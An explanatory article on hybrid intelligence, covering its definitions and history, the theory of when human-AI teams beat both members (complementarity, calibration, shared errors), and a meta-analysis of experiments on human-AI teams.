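# Hybrid intelligence and moral decisions: combining human and machine judgement by design

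## What hybrid intelligence means

Hybrid intelligence is a research programme in artificial intelligence (AI) that aims to build systems that work with people as partners rather than replace them. The term took its present meaning around 2019 and 2020, in papers by a German and Swiss group and a much larger Dutch one, though engineers had described thinking partnerships between people and computers as early as 1960. The programme's premise is that people and machines have different strengths, so together they can achieve what neither could alone. Its standard examples come from medicine, teaching and science. From the beginning, its founders also wanted systems that behave responsibly and, more ambitiously, systems that can reason about right and wrong together with their users.

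### The definition and its parts

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence, "augmenting human intellect and capabilities instead of replacing them". Its purpose is to make meaningful decisions, act appropriately, and reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone.

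That sentence contains two different standards. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone, whether or not the AI alone would do better still. Suppose a doctor reads 70 scans in 100 correctly, a program reads 90, and the doctor with the program reads 80. The program has augmented the doctor, but the hospital would get more correct readings from the program alone. The clause about goals out of reach for either sets a much higher standard, which researchers call complementarity. To meet it, the doctor and the program together would have to read more than 90 scans correctly. The paper's own examples do not always meet this second standard. In one, a pharmaceutical scientist and a virtual assistant find out in a day that a compound has already failed its tests, which the scientist could have found out alone in weeks.

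Akata and colleagues add that hybrid systems must take ethical, legal and societal considerations into account, along with human expertise and intentions. Values are therefore part of the concept itself, rather than a check made afterwards. But the definition's main moral terms, "meaningful" and "appropriate", are open to interpretation, so two people could accept the definition in full and still disagree about every hard case.

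Akata and colleagues were motivated by worries about both people and machines. People handle probabilities badly, favour their own group and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The machines of 2020 could match experts only in a narrow range of tasks, and users were liable to trust them outside it. The researchers wanted machines that would challenge human thinking without controlling it.

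### Four research challenges

They divide the work into four challenges: hybrid intelligence should be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable.

Human teams work partly because their members keep track of what the others believe and intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. One question about collaboration is how to design a computational version good enough for planning joint work. This reasoning can be nested, as when a negotiator has to work out what the other side thinks the negotiator is planning. In earlier simulations, such second-order reasoning helped in both competitive and cooperative settings.

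A typical question for adaptive systems is how a machine can follow changes in a user's preferences or tasks without relearning everything each time. This is in tension with safety, because a system that keeps learning may learn something undesirable, and it becomes harder to reconstruct why it made a particular past decision.

Akata and colleagues ask how anyone can evaluate the quality and strength of the explanations a system gives. A later experiment at the Hybrid Intelligence Centre shows why this is hard. Bart Verheij and the doctoral student Cor Steging wrote a formal model of a rule in Dutch law on compensation for damages, generated data from it, and trained a machine-learning model on the data. The University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) reports that the trained model mostly gave the right answers but failed to recover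 the rule behind them, a failure that scoring the answers alone would not have revealed.

Responsibility is the challenge that matters most for moral decisions. It includes how to measure a system's ethical, legal and societal performance, and how a system that follows its designers' rules compares with one that learned its behaviour. Akata and colleagues distinguish ethical reasoning *about* hybrid systems from ethical reasoning *by* them. In the first, lawyers and regulators work out who is liable when a partly autonomous machine causes harm (proposals include strict liability for manufacturers and a reversed burden of proof), and designers work out whose values the system should respect. In the second, the machine does some of the moral reasoning, which raises the questions of whether it can grasp ethics, whose ethics programmers should give it, and whether it should be held accountable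 for the results. Some researchers translate a well-known moral theory into code. Others let users state their norms and values while the system is running, so that person and machine reach the ethical decision together. This interactive approach is closer to the spirit of the programme, but it leaves open what the system should do when two users state opposite values.

### Partners that learn, and an old ambiguity

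A year before the Dutch agenda, *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) proposed a definition from the field of business information systems. It defines hybrid intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with results superior to what each could accomplish separately, and with both continuing to improve by learning from each other. The Dutch definition does not require this mutual learning. The requirement changes how one would test a system, because good results today are not enough if neither the person nor the machine improves over time.

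Dellermann and colleagues' main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat world-class players at the board game Go. It first learned from human experts' moves and later played moves no expert had imagined, which players then adopted in their own games. This is mutual learning, but an odd example of partnership, since AlphaGo played against the champions and did not need their help during the games. Dellermann and colleagues accept this and say the two sides need not always share the same goals.

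Their definition is now the established one, according to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), but people still disagree about what it describes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) contains the complaint that proponents waver between treating AI as a tool that extends human plans and treating it as a thinking agent in its own right. The difference matters morally because a tool leaves responsibility with its user, whereas an agent raises the question of what it might itself be responsible for.

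Both pictures go back to the early 1960s. The picture of the computer as a partner comes from the psychologist Licklider (1960). *Man-Computer Symbiosis* compares people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares for a decision. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs.

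The idea of the computer as a tool comes from Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the United States Air Force. By augmentation, Engelbart meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve the combination of a trained person with artefacts, language and methods. In his example, an architect draws a building at a screen with a computer as "clerk". The computer is not expected to design the building alone. It does calculations for the architect, such as working out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

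### What hybrid intelligence is not

Full automation takes the person out of the decision. Licklider noticed that people often stay in automated systems only to do what engineers failed to automate, and he did not consider this partnership.

In decision support, a program supplies a forecast or recommendation and a person decides what to do, as when a program estimates the risk of cancer from a scan and a doctor chooses the treatment. *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021) left older research on decision support out of its survey because that research either did not address continuous learning or did not use machine learning. By that test, a diagnostic program that learns from its doctor's corrections would count as hybrid intelligence, and the same program with learning switched off would not, even though the doctor decides in both cases.

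In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people label examples, tune settings and correct errors to train a better machine. Akata and colleagues also want reciprocity between people and machines.

The phrase "human in the loop" usually describes a different arrangement, in which a person must act, approve or be able to intervene before a machine's output takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find this usage so confused that they propose splitting it. They call a person whose contribution is required for any decision a "gate", and only this person is in the loop. Someone who can veto a decision that would otherwise go through is a "switch", and is *on* the loop. Common usage calls both "in the loop". Neither role guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. For example, a doctor whose signature is required is still a gate even if they sign every form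 unread.

Baum and Laux reserve the term hybrid intelligence for a tighter coupling of human and machine than most writers require. Their example is a surgeon who sees organs beneath the tissue through an augmented-reality display, and whose judgement could not have the same content without the machine. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram after a program has flagged it does not qualify.

"Hybrid AI" often refers to systems that combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules and logic. Such a system can run without human involvement. Hybrid AI still overlaps with hybrid intelligence, because Akata and colleagues want to combine the adaptivity of learning with the precision and readability of symbolic rules.

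### The Dutch centre and its conferences

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre has run since 2020 and is funded until 2029 by a ten-year grant from the Dutch Research Council's Gravitation programme. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) puts the grant at 19 million euros, and Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* at 20 million. The founding members were the two Amsterdam universities and those of Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. According to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, which probably explains why some accounts count seven universities. The computer scientist Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam leads the Centre. His slides, *Hybrid Intelligence*, list about 50 faculty members and three cohorts of doctoral students and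 postdocs: 30 people for 2020 to 2023, 20 for 2023 to 2026, and 25 for 2025 to 2028.

One of its case studies shows what the researchers think is missing from existing machines. In 2020 the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam bought a robotic microscope that recognises speech and tracks instruments. The microsurgeon Dalibor Vasilic called its possibilities endless, but two years later he said, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it." The microscope had no information about his plan and could not predict what he would do next.

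The Centre also started a conference series, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI). VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* traces it from Amsterdam through Munich and Malmö to Pisa. The fifth edition took place in Brussels from 6 to 10 July 2026. VU Amsterdam's *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026) describes workshops there on health care and "frictional design", the practice of building small obstacles into an interface so that people do not accept a machine's output too easily.

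### Which assumptions of 2020 have aged

Akata and colleagues wrote that AI fell short on general world knowledge, common sense, collaboration, adaptability, responsibility and explanation. They also called AI systems "idiots savants", expert in a very narrow range. The leading models are no longer that narrow. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that models score near the maximum on many of the classic tests in science, mathematics and coding.

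It is no longer true in general that AI lacks common sense when it works with text. SimpleBench tests this with over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps, which ordinary people find fairly easy. People averaged 83.7 per cent on it. Tabbit (2026) describes a September 2026 snapshot in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 per cent. The human average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it is safer to conclude that the model matches people than that it outperforms them.

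People still understand pictures and film much better than AI models do. The test Humanity's Sixth Sense has 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room holds unspoken authority. People scored 93.1 per cent and the best of 25 models scored 53.6, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). About 94 per cent of the models' errors came from missing visual cues, and only 5 per cent from faulty reasoning. Models are also inconsistent. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of whether models answer elementary questions correctly every time. Models improved considerably on it within six months, but Google was still asking the public for everyday questions that they get wrong.

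Responsibility is on the same 2020 list, but it is a different kind of item because no test score can determine who must answer for a decision.

If the case for human participation rests on the weaknesses of machines, it will weaken as machines improve, unless some useful difference between people and machines lasts. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and offers two other grounds for participation. The first is that people may need to authorise what they are accountable for, or may value what they learn by taking part. The second is that the goal of some activities becomes definite only while people are working towards it, so it cannot simply be given to a machine in advance. Licklider had already conceded in 1960 that machines would probably outdo the human brain eventually, and thought the partnership before then might last 10 or 500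 years.

### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one kidney is available and two patients could receive it. Patient A would gain 12 years of life and has waited 2 years. Patient B would gain 8 years and has waited 5.

Part of this decision has an answer key, usually called ground truth in research papers: an agreed correct answer for each case against which decisions can be scored. The 12 and the 8 are forecasts, and doctors can check such forecasts against what happens, but only across many patients, because nobody can observe how long the same person would have lived both with and without the transplant. An AI can measurably augment a doctor on this part of the decision.

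The choice between A and B, by contrast, depends on how much waiting should count. Let *w* be the number of years of gained life that one year of waiting is worth. Patient A then scores 12 + 2*w* and patient B scores 8 + 5*w*, so B comes out ahead once *w* is greater than 4/3. A machine can do this sum and show the doctor exactly where the ranking changes. But transplant records don't show what *w* should be, or whether waiting and benefit belong on one scale at all. Informed and reasonable people disagree about this, which makes it a contested moral question. Dellermann and colleagues similarly noted in 2019 that complex management problems typically have no specific ground truth, yet the same paper defines hybrid intelligence by its superior results.

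## When a human-AI team can beat both of its members

The doctor and the program that read scans together in the earlier example did not achieve complementarity, because the program did better alone. A pair can achieve it only if its members make different mistakes and the pair has some way to know, case by case, whose answer to use. Most of the theory concerns how hard this is to know.

### The definition and its two sources

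Researchers define complementarity in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a decision falls from the correct answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a house valuation it can be the gap between the estimate and the sale price. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, average the loss over the same set of cases for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. The team achieves complementarity when its loss is lower than the smaller of the two individual losses:

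*L*(team) < min{*L*(person), *L*(AI)}

The inequality is strict, so a team that only ties with its better member does not satisfy it. The comparison has to include the AI's own score because a person can beat their unaided record by always following a more accurate AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues that, ethical and legal considerations aside, there is then no reason to involve the person.

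Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in information and ability between people and AI. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical records, while a program may have only the pixels of the scan. But a driver-assistance system uses laser measurements that the driver cannot see. Even with identical information, a person and a program may process it differently. People can learn a task from a few trials and draw on what they know about the physical and social world, while programs can detect small variations in data and process far more of it.

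A difference between the members helps the team only on cases that the stronger member would get wrong. The radiologist's knowledge of a patient's history adds nothing if the program would have diagnosed that patient correctly without it.

### One hundred diagnoses

Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right and a program gets 85. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the program is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the doctor is. The cases then divide as follows.

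| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 68 | 12 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 17 | 3 |

The team can score at most 97, by picking the right answer whenever either member has it. The doctor and the program disagree on 29 cases. If the team keeps every answer on which they agree, it starts with 68 right and gains one for each disagreement it settles correctly. It beats the program only if it settles more than 17 of the 29 correctly. Tossing a coin would settle 14 or 15 correctly on average, which would put the team ahead of the doctor but behind the program.

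The team's score can also be calculated from the program's 85. Each time the doctor rightly overrides the program, the team gains one, and each time the doctor wrongly overrides it, the team loses one. Ten overrides, seven of them right, would bring the team to 89. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule. If the AI is the more accurate member and the team keeps all agreed answers, the team achieves complementarity exactly when its overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong. This is hard to achieve here because the doctor is right in only 12 of the 29 disagreements, so a doctor who overrode the program in a random selection of them would usually be wrong.

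Campagner and colleagues check their conditions on seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then decided. In one dataset, radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. They kept their own answer in 440 cases where the AI disagreed, and were right in 202 of them, so their final accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 76 per cent alone and 80 per cent for the AI. Complementarity appeared in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI.

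Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the other four datasets a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit that explanation poorly, because in all four the clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements. The clinicians often overrode the AI, but could not tell well enough when it was wrong. A stronger AI also makes this harder simply because it leaves fewer disagreements in which the person is right.

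### How shared errors lower the ceiling

Independent errors are a favourable assumption. The next table keeps the doctor at 80 and the program at 85, and changes only the number of cases that both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Ceiling | Needed to beat the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 100 | more than 20 of 35 (57%) |
| 3 | 29 | 97 | more than 17 of 29 (59%) |
| 9 | 17 | 91 | more than 11 of 17 (65%) |
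| 15 | 5 | 85 | impossible |

Overlap between the two members' errors lowers the team's best possible score and raises the share of disagreements it has to settle correctly to beat both members. In the bottom row, the doctor is wrong wherever the program is wrong, so the doctor's answers can't correct any of the program's errors.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort the same distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. To measure how far people and machines overlap, they estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that two judges gave to each category. It was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs.

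In their model, when two equally able judges have a correlation of ρ, their combined signal is √(2/(1+ρ)) times as strong as one judge's. The gain is 41 per cent at a correlation of zero, about 20 per cent at 0.4, 8 per cent at 0.7 and nothing at 1. A second opinion from a judge of the other kind would therefore help more than one from an equally good judge of the same kind.

Steyvers and colleagues use a different test from the definition above, counting a mixed pair as complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of programs. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the program had fairly similar accuracy, and the study's statistical model predicts some such limit even if their scores were entirely uncorrelated. Because this model combined the answers, the experiment shows more about what a team could achieve than about what people would achieve. On the least distorted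 pictures, the model got 93.3 per cent right when it used both kinds of confidence score and corrected for each judge's typical errors, and 89.5 per cent when it used the labels alone. The gap was wider on the most distorted pictures, at 74.8 against 63.6 per cent.

The image programs in that experiment learned from labelled photographs. Large language models may share more of people's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's predictions with those of language models on questions about future events and the results of social science experiments, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

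### Answers that neither member gave

The ceiling of 97 assumes that the team always gives one of its members' answers. Hemmer and colleagues treat choosing between those answers as only part of what a team could gain. In their example, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, a person gets 15 wrong, and both fail on 5. The person is right on 8 of the AI's 13 errors, which the researchers call inherent potential. The other 5 are collaborative potential, because the team can get them right only by working out an answer that neither member had. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a program that finds no cancer. If the two shared what each had found, they might reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour.

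A human-AI team can beat both of its members even on yes-or-no questions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each flag 70 per cent of ill people and 1 per cent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. Among a million people, each flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy. One judge's flag therefore means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which gives neither good reason to diagnose anybody alone. About 490 ill people and 100 healthy people are flagged by both, so two flags together mean an 83 per cent chance, and the team can diagnose people whom each member alone would have declared healthy.

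A team can beat both members at estimating quantities by averaging their estimates. If a house is worth 300,000 euros and the two estimates are 280,000 and 330,000, the average is off by only 5,000. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the team's average error must be lower than the average error from taking the better member's answer on each case. A team that only chooses between its members' answers can never meet this standard, because at best it matches the better member on each case.

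Ferrario also proves that on yes-or-no questions a team cannot meet the standard by choosing a probability between its members' two. If one member gives an event a probability of 0.7, the other gives it 0.9, and the event happens, no number in between does better than 0.9. This result doesn't rule out the rare-disease team, because its members each start at 6.5 per cent and together reach 83 per cent. But the standard is very strict as a general test. In the hundred diagnoses, a team that got 95 right would fail it, despite making only a third as many mistakes as the program.

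### Why calibration is not enough

If each member knew how reliable its own answers were, the team might follow whoever was surer. This self-knowledge is usually called calibration. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, of all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 70 per cent chance of recovery, 70 per cent recover.

Calibration can be coarse or fine. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, therefore define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. This forecaster is calibrated over all days as a single group. A forecaster who separated cloudy mornings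 from clear ones, and was right on average within each group, would be more finely calibrated.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration alone cannot make collaboration safe. They consider judges who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a question is yes, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible set of cases, it gets at least as large a share of answers right as the *worst* judge. They show that any reliable rule must always follow the same judge, with one exception for judges who are certain.

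An example with 15 patients at each of two clinics shows why. At each clinic, a doctor and a program both estimate the probability that each patient is ill. The pairs of estimates are the same at both clinics, and only the outcomes differ.

| Estimates | Patients | Ill at clinic A | Ill at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Both 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0.9, the other 0.2 (once each way) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

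At each clinic, the doctor gives ten patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and nine of them are. The doctor gives another five a 0.2 probability, and one of them is ill. The doctor and the program are both perfectly calibrated, and each alone gets 13 of the 15 patients right.

The team's result depends on the two patients on whom the doctor and the program disagree. Averaging 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.55, so the team declares both patients ill. Following the more confident judge gives the same answer, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is. At clinic A both patients are healthy, and the team gets 12 right, fewer than either member. At clinic B both are ill, and the same rule gets 14 right. The opposite rule, which declares a patient healthy whenever the judges disagree, gets 14 right at clinic A and 12 at clinic B. The team can't tell which clinic it is in from the doctor's and the program's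 separate records.

The proof generalises this trick. Any rule that does not always follow the same judge must sometimes contradict each of them. Peng and colleagues build cases in which these contradictions are mistakes, then combine them so that the rule does worse than every judge.

The exception is when a calibrated judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Such a judge is never wrong on those cases, so no one else's information could improve the judgement. A probability of 0.95 does not give this guarantee. At clinic A, the doctor's predictions of 0.9 are right nine times in ten overall, but wrong on the one patient to whom the program gives 0.2. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one member make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors. However, the guarantee requires calibrated certainty, which is much rarer than feeling certain. Nalisnick and colleagues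 note that people are typically not good at giving calibrated confidence statements.

### What a team needs to know

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not how often collaboration succeeds, and it excludes only rules that use nothing except the judges' probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that let other methods succeed.

One condition is that the judges' errors are independent. If three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. But a doctor and a program that study the same scan may not err independently.

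The other is a joint record of past cases, showing what the doctor answered, what the program answered and what turned out to be true. From this, clinic A could learn that its patients are healthy when the doctor and the program disagree, and get 14 right. Programs can also learn from such records when to pass a case to a person. Separate records for the doctor and the program, however good, would not be enough.

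Even with a joint record, combining answers can lose some of what the person knows. A program usually receives only the doctor's final yes or no, so it cannot distinguish a yes given with 60 per cent confidence from one given with 95. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible combination of that single answer with the program's forecast generally loses the doctor's calibration. Suppose the doctor knows that frail patients face more risk, and the program has no information about frailty. The combined forecast can then be right on average but too low for frail patients and too high for robust ones.

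Joint records are scarce where outcomes take years or where the AI keeps changing. Byun and Wilder work out what a person without them would need to believe to be sure of benefiting from an AI. Their standard is augmentation, since they compare the result only with the person alone. In their model, a person and an AI each make an imperfect prediction of some quantity. The person can see how the AI's predictions compare with their own, but does not know how closely the AI's track the truth. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) Let γ be the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and let *N* be the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is error. A rule that is sure to help exists only if

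γ < δ × *N*

If the person's and the AI's errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative, and any AI known to track the truth at all can help. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human forecaster. For an excellent forecaster, *N* is close to zero, so even a small positive correlation is enough to remove the guarantee. Since language models' errors do correlate positively with people's, the condition is hardest for the best experts to meet. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, because the reason to use the AI becomes the person's own weakness.

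### Counting the same evidence twice

Records and beliefs determine what an ideal team could achieve. Amin and colleagues add what happens when the person uses the AI badly. For common measures of loss, including squared error, they prove that

improvement over the person alone = the AI's added information − the cost of misusing it

The AI's added information is the improvement a perfect user would get from it. The loss from misuse is how much worse the actual user does than the perfect one. If this loss is larger than the added information, the person would have done better without the AI.

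Amin and colleagues study a kind of misuse called double-counting. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan, and then learns that an AI program has also flagged possible cancer, may become more confident even though the program was responding to the same shadow. They measure this danger by information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

In their model, the person and the AI estimate a quantity from a pool of equally good clues. Suppose everyone starts with general knowledge worth 10 clues, and the person has 10 more. A judge who uses each clue once has an average squared error of 1 divided by the number of clues, so the person alone has an error of 1/20. Now suppose the person adds the AI's clues to their own without noticing that some are the same. The error becomes (*T* + 2*S*)/*T*², where *T* is the total with shared clues counted twice and *S* is the number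 shared. The table shows the errors multiplied by 1,000, for an overlap of two thirds.

| AI's clues (shared) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, counting once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 50.0 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| 9 (6) | 50.0 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 43.5 |
| 12 (8) | 50.0 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 41.7 |

With 3 clues, the AI could reduce the person's error by 2.4, but double-counting adds 3.4, so the person does better without the AI. With 9 clues, the AI's contribution outweighs the double-counting, and the pair does better than either member alone. With 12 clues, the AI alone does better than the double-counting pair.

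With an overlap of two thirds, then, the person alone does best at first, followed by the pair and finally the AI alone as the AI improves. If the overlap is below one half, the AI's help benefits the person from the start, so the only switch is from the pair to the AI alone. If the overlap is above three quarters (with these numbers), the pair is never the best choice, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person to the AI when the AI becomes more accurate.

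### Does automation win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. In the last column of the table, however, a person who counts each clue once beats the AI alone in every row. Amin and colleagues prove that such a person always gains from an AI's help, so automation is never the better choice. Automation's advantage in their model therefore comes entirely from people misusing the AI, and training or a better interface could reduce that misuse. For example, a program might show which of its reasons rest on evidence the doctor has already seen.

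The conclusion also depends on how much the person's clues overlap with the AI's. If they share none, double-counting does no harm, and the pair still outperforms both members however strong the AI becomes.

Whether the pair can beat both of its members also depends on how much evidence the AI can reach. Suppose the person has 20 clues and the AI can never obtain more than 15, 3 of which the person also has. When the AI has all 15, the double-counting pair has an error of 25.2, against 33.3 for the person and 40.0 for the AI. With the same overlap, the AI would need about 64 clues to overtake the pair. A general practitioner who has known a family for decades might be in this position. But if the clinic begins to record and transcribe every consultation, the AI gains clues and the practitioner has less to add. Once the AI has every clue that the person has, even a perfect user can only match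 it.

"Automation" here means the AI deciding without any information from the person, so the model leaves out a program that receives the person's clues and counts each of them once. Such a program would achieve the errors in the last column, which are lower than those of the AI alone or the double-counting pair. Steyvers and colleagues combined people's answers with a program's in roughly this way. The person would still supply evidence but would no longer decide. The accuracy argument alone therefore gives stronger support to human input than to human decision-making.

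### What complementarity is evidence of

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers should stop treating complementarity as the single gold standard for teams. They object that it lacks a settled theoretical basis and that researchers can compute it only once they know the right answers. A doctor therefore cannot use it to decide whether to trust an AI program about a current patient.

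Complementarity is also purely relative, so a team can achieve it even when both members and the team perform poorly. A person who gets 30 cases in 100 right and an AI that gets 35 achieve it with a joint score of 40. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some of the people affected. A team can achieve complementarity by getting 90 patients in 100 right where the AI alone gets 85, even if the score for the ten patients from a minority group falls from nine to five. The definition also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the extra work it takes, so one extra correct diagnosis that doubles the doctor's working hours counts the same as ten that take no extra time.

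Ferrario and colleagues propose a more modest role for complementarity. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives good results. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI program wants to know whether that process is reliable. Past complementarity is some evidence that it is, because it suggests that either the doctor or the program alone would have done worse.

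Beating both of its members is neither necessary nor sufficient for a team to be reliable. No team can beat a perfect AI, yet a doctor who always followed one would be reliable. A team that scores 40 in 100 is unreliable even if it beats both of its members. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want other evidence, such as whether the team is predicting the right thing, whether its accuracy holds for different groups of patients, and whether someone checks its performance after the software changes.

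This demotion is sensible, but it leaves open how quickly the evidence goes out of date. A record of complementarity describes a particular person, AI and way of working together, and an update to the AI can change which errors the person and the AI share. Building the record also requires known correct answers, which the kidney decision has only for its medical forecasts.

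## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

In theory, a human-AI team can outperform both of its members, but this isn't guaranteed, and only experiments can show how often it happens. Researchers have run hundreds of them. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, but the team does worse than its better member alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of the AI or scored performance in several ways.

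The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code. To put the results on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 would mean a gain of 6.4 points in the average score.

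That was the average gain of people with an AI over people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. The team's *g* was −0.23 compared with the better of the two working alone, which would be a loss of 2.3 points in the exam.

The next table breaks down the comparison between the team and its better member. A positive number means the team beat both members on average. The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, there may have been no real difference.

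| Comparisons | Team against better member (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Human-AI teams did better on creative tasks than on decisions, and the difference is statistically significant. But only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creative tasks, and the average gain in those could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in, so the human and the machine can each do what they do best.

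Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. When identifying birds in pictures, they were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone.

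Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If their errors were independent, only one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right on about 48 of 100 hotel reviews. For the team to score 69, people must have chosen correctly on about 29 of those, whereas always following the AI would have given 33 correct answers. With the bird pictures, only one of the two would be right on about 36 of 100, and people chose correctly on about 31 of those.

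### How far to trust the average

About 98 per cent of the variation in the comparisons between teams and their better member came from real differences between studies rather than from chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or office. Choosing the better member after seeing the scores also counts slightly against the team when the human and the machine score closely, because luck helps decide which of them looks better.

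Bias in the other direction may have made the 0.64 too high. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared teams with their better member.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the collection, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps or harms. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall.

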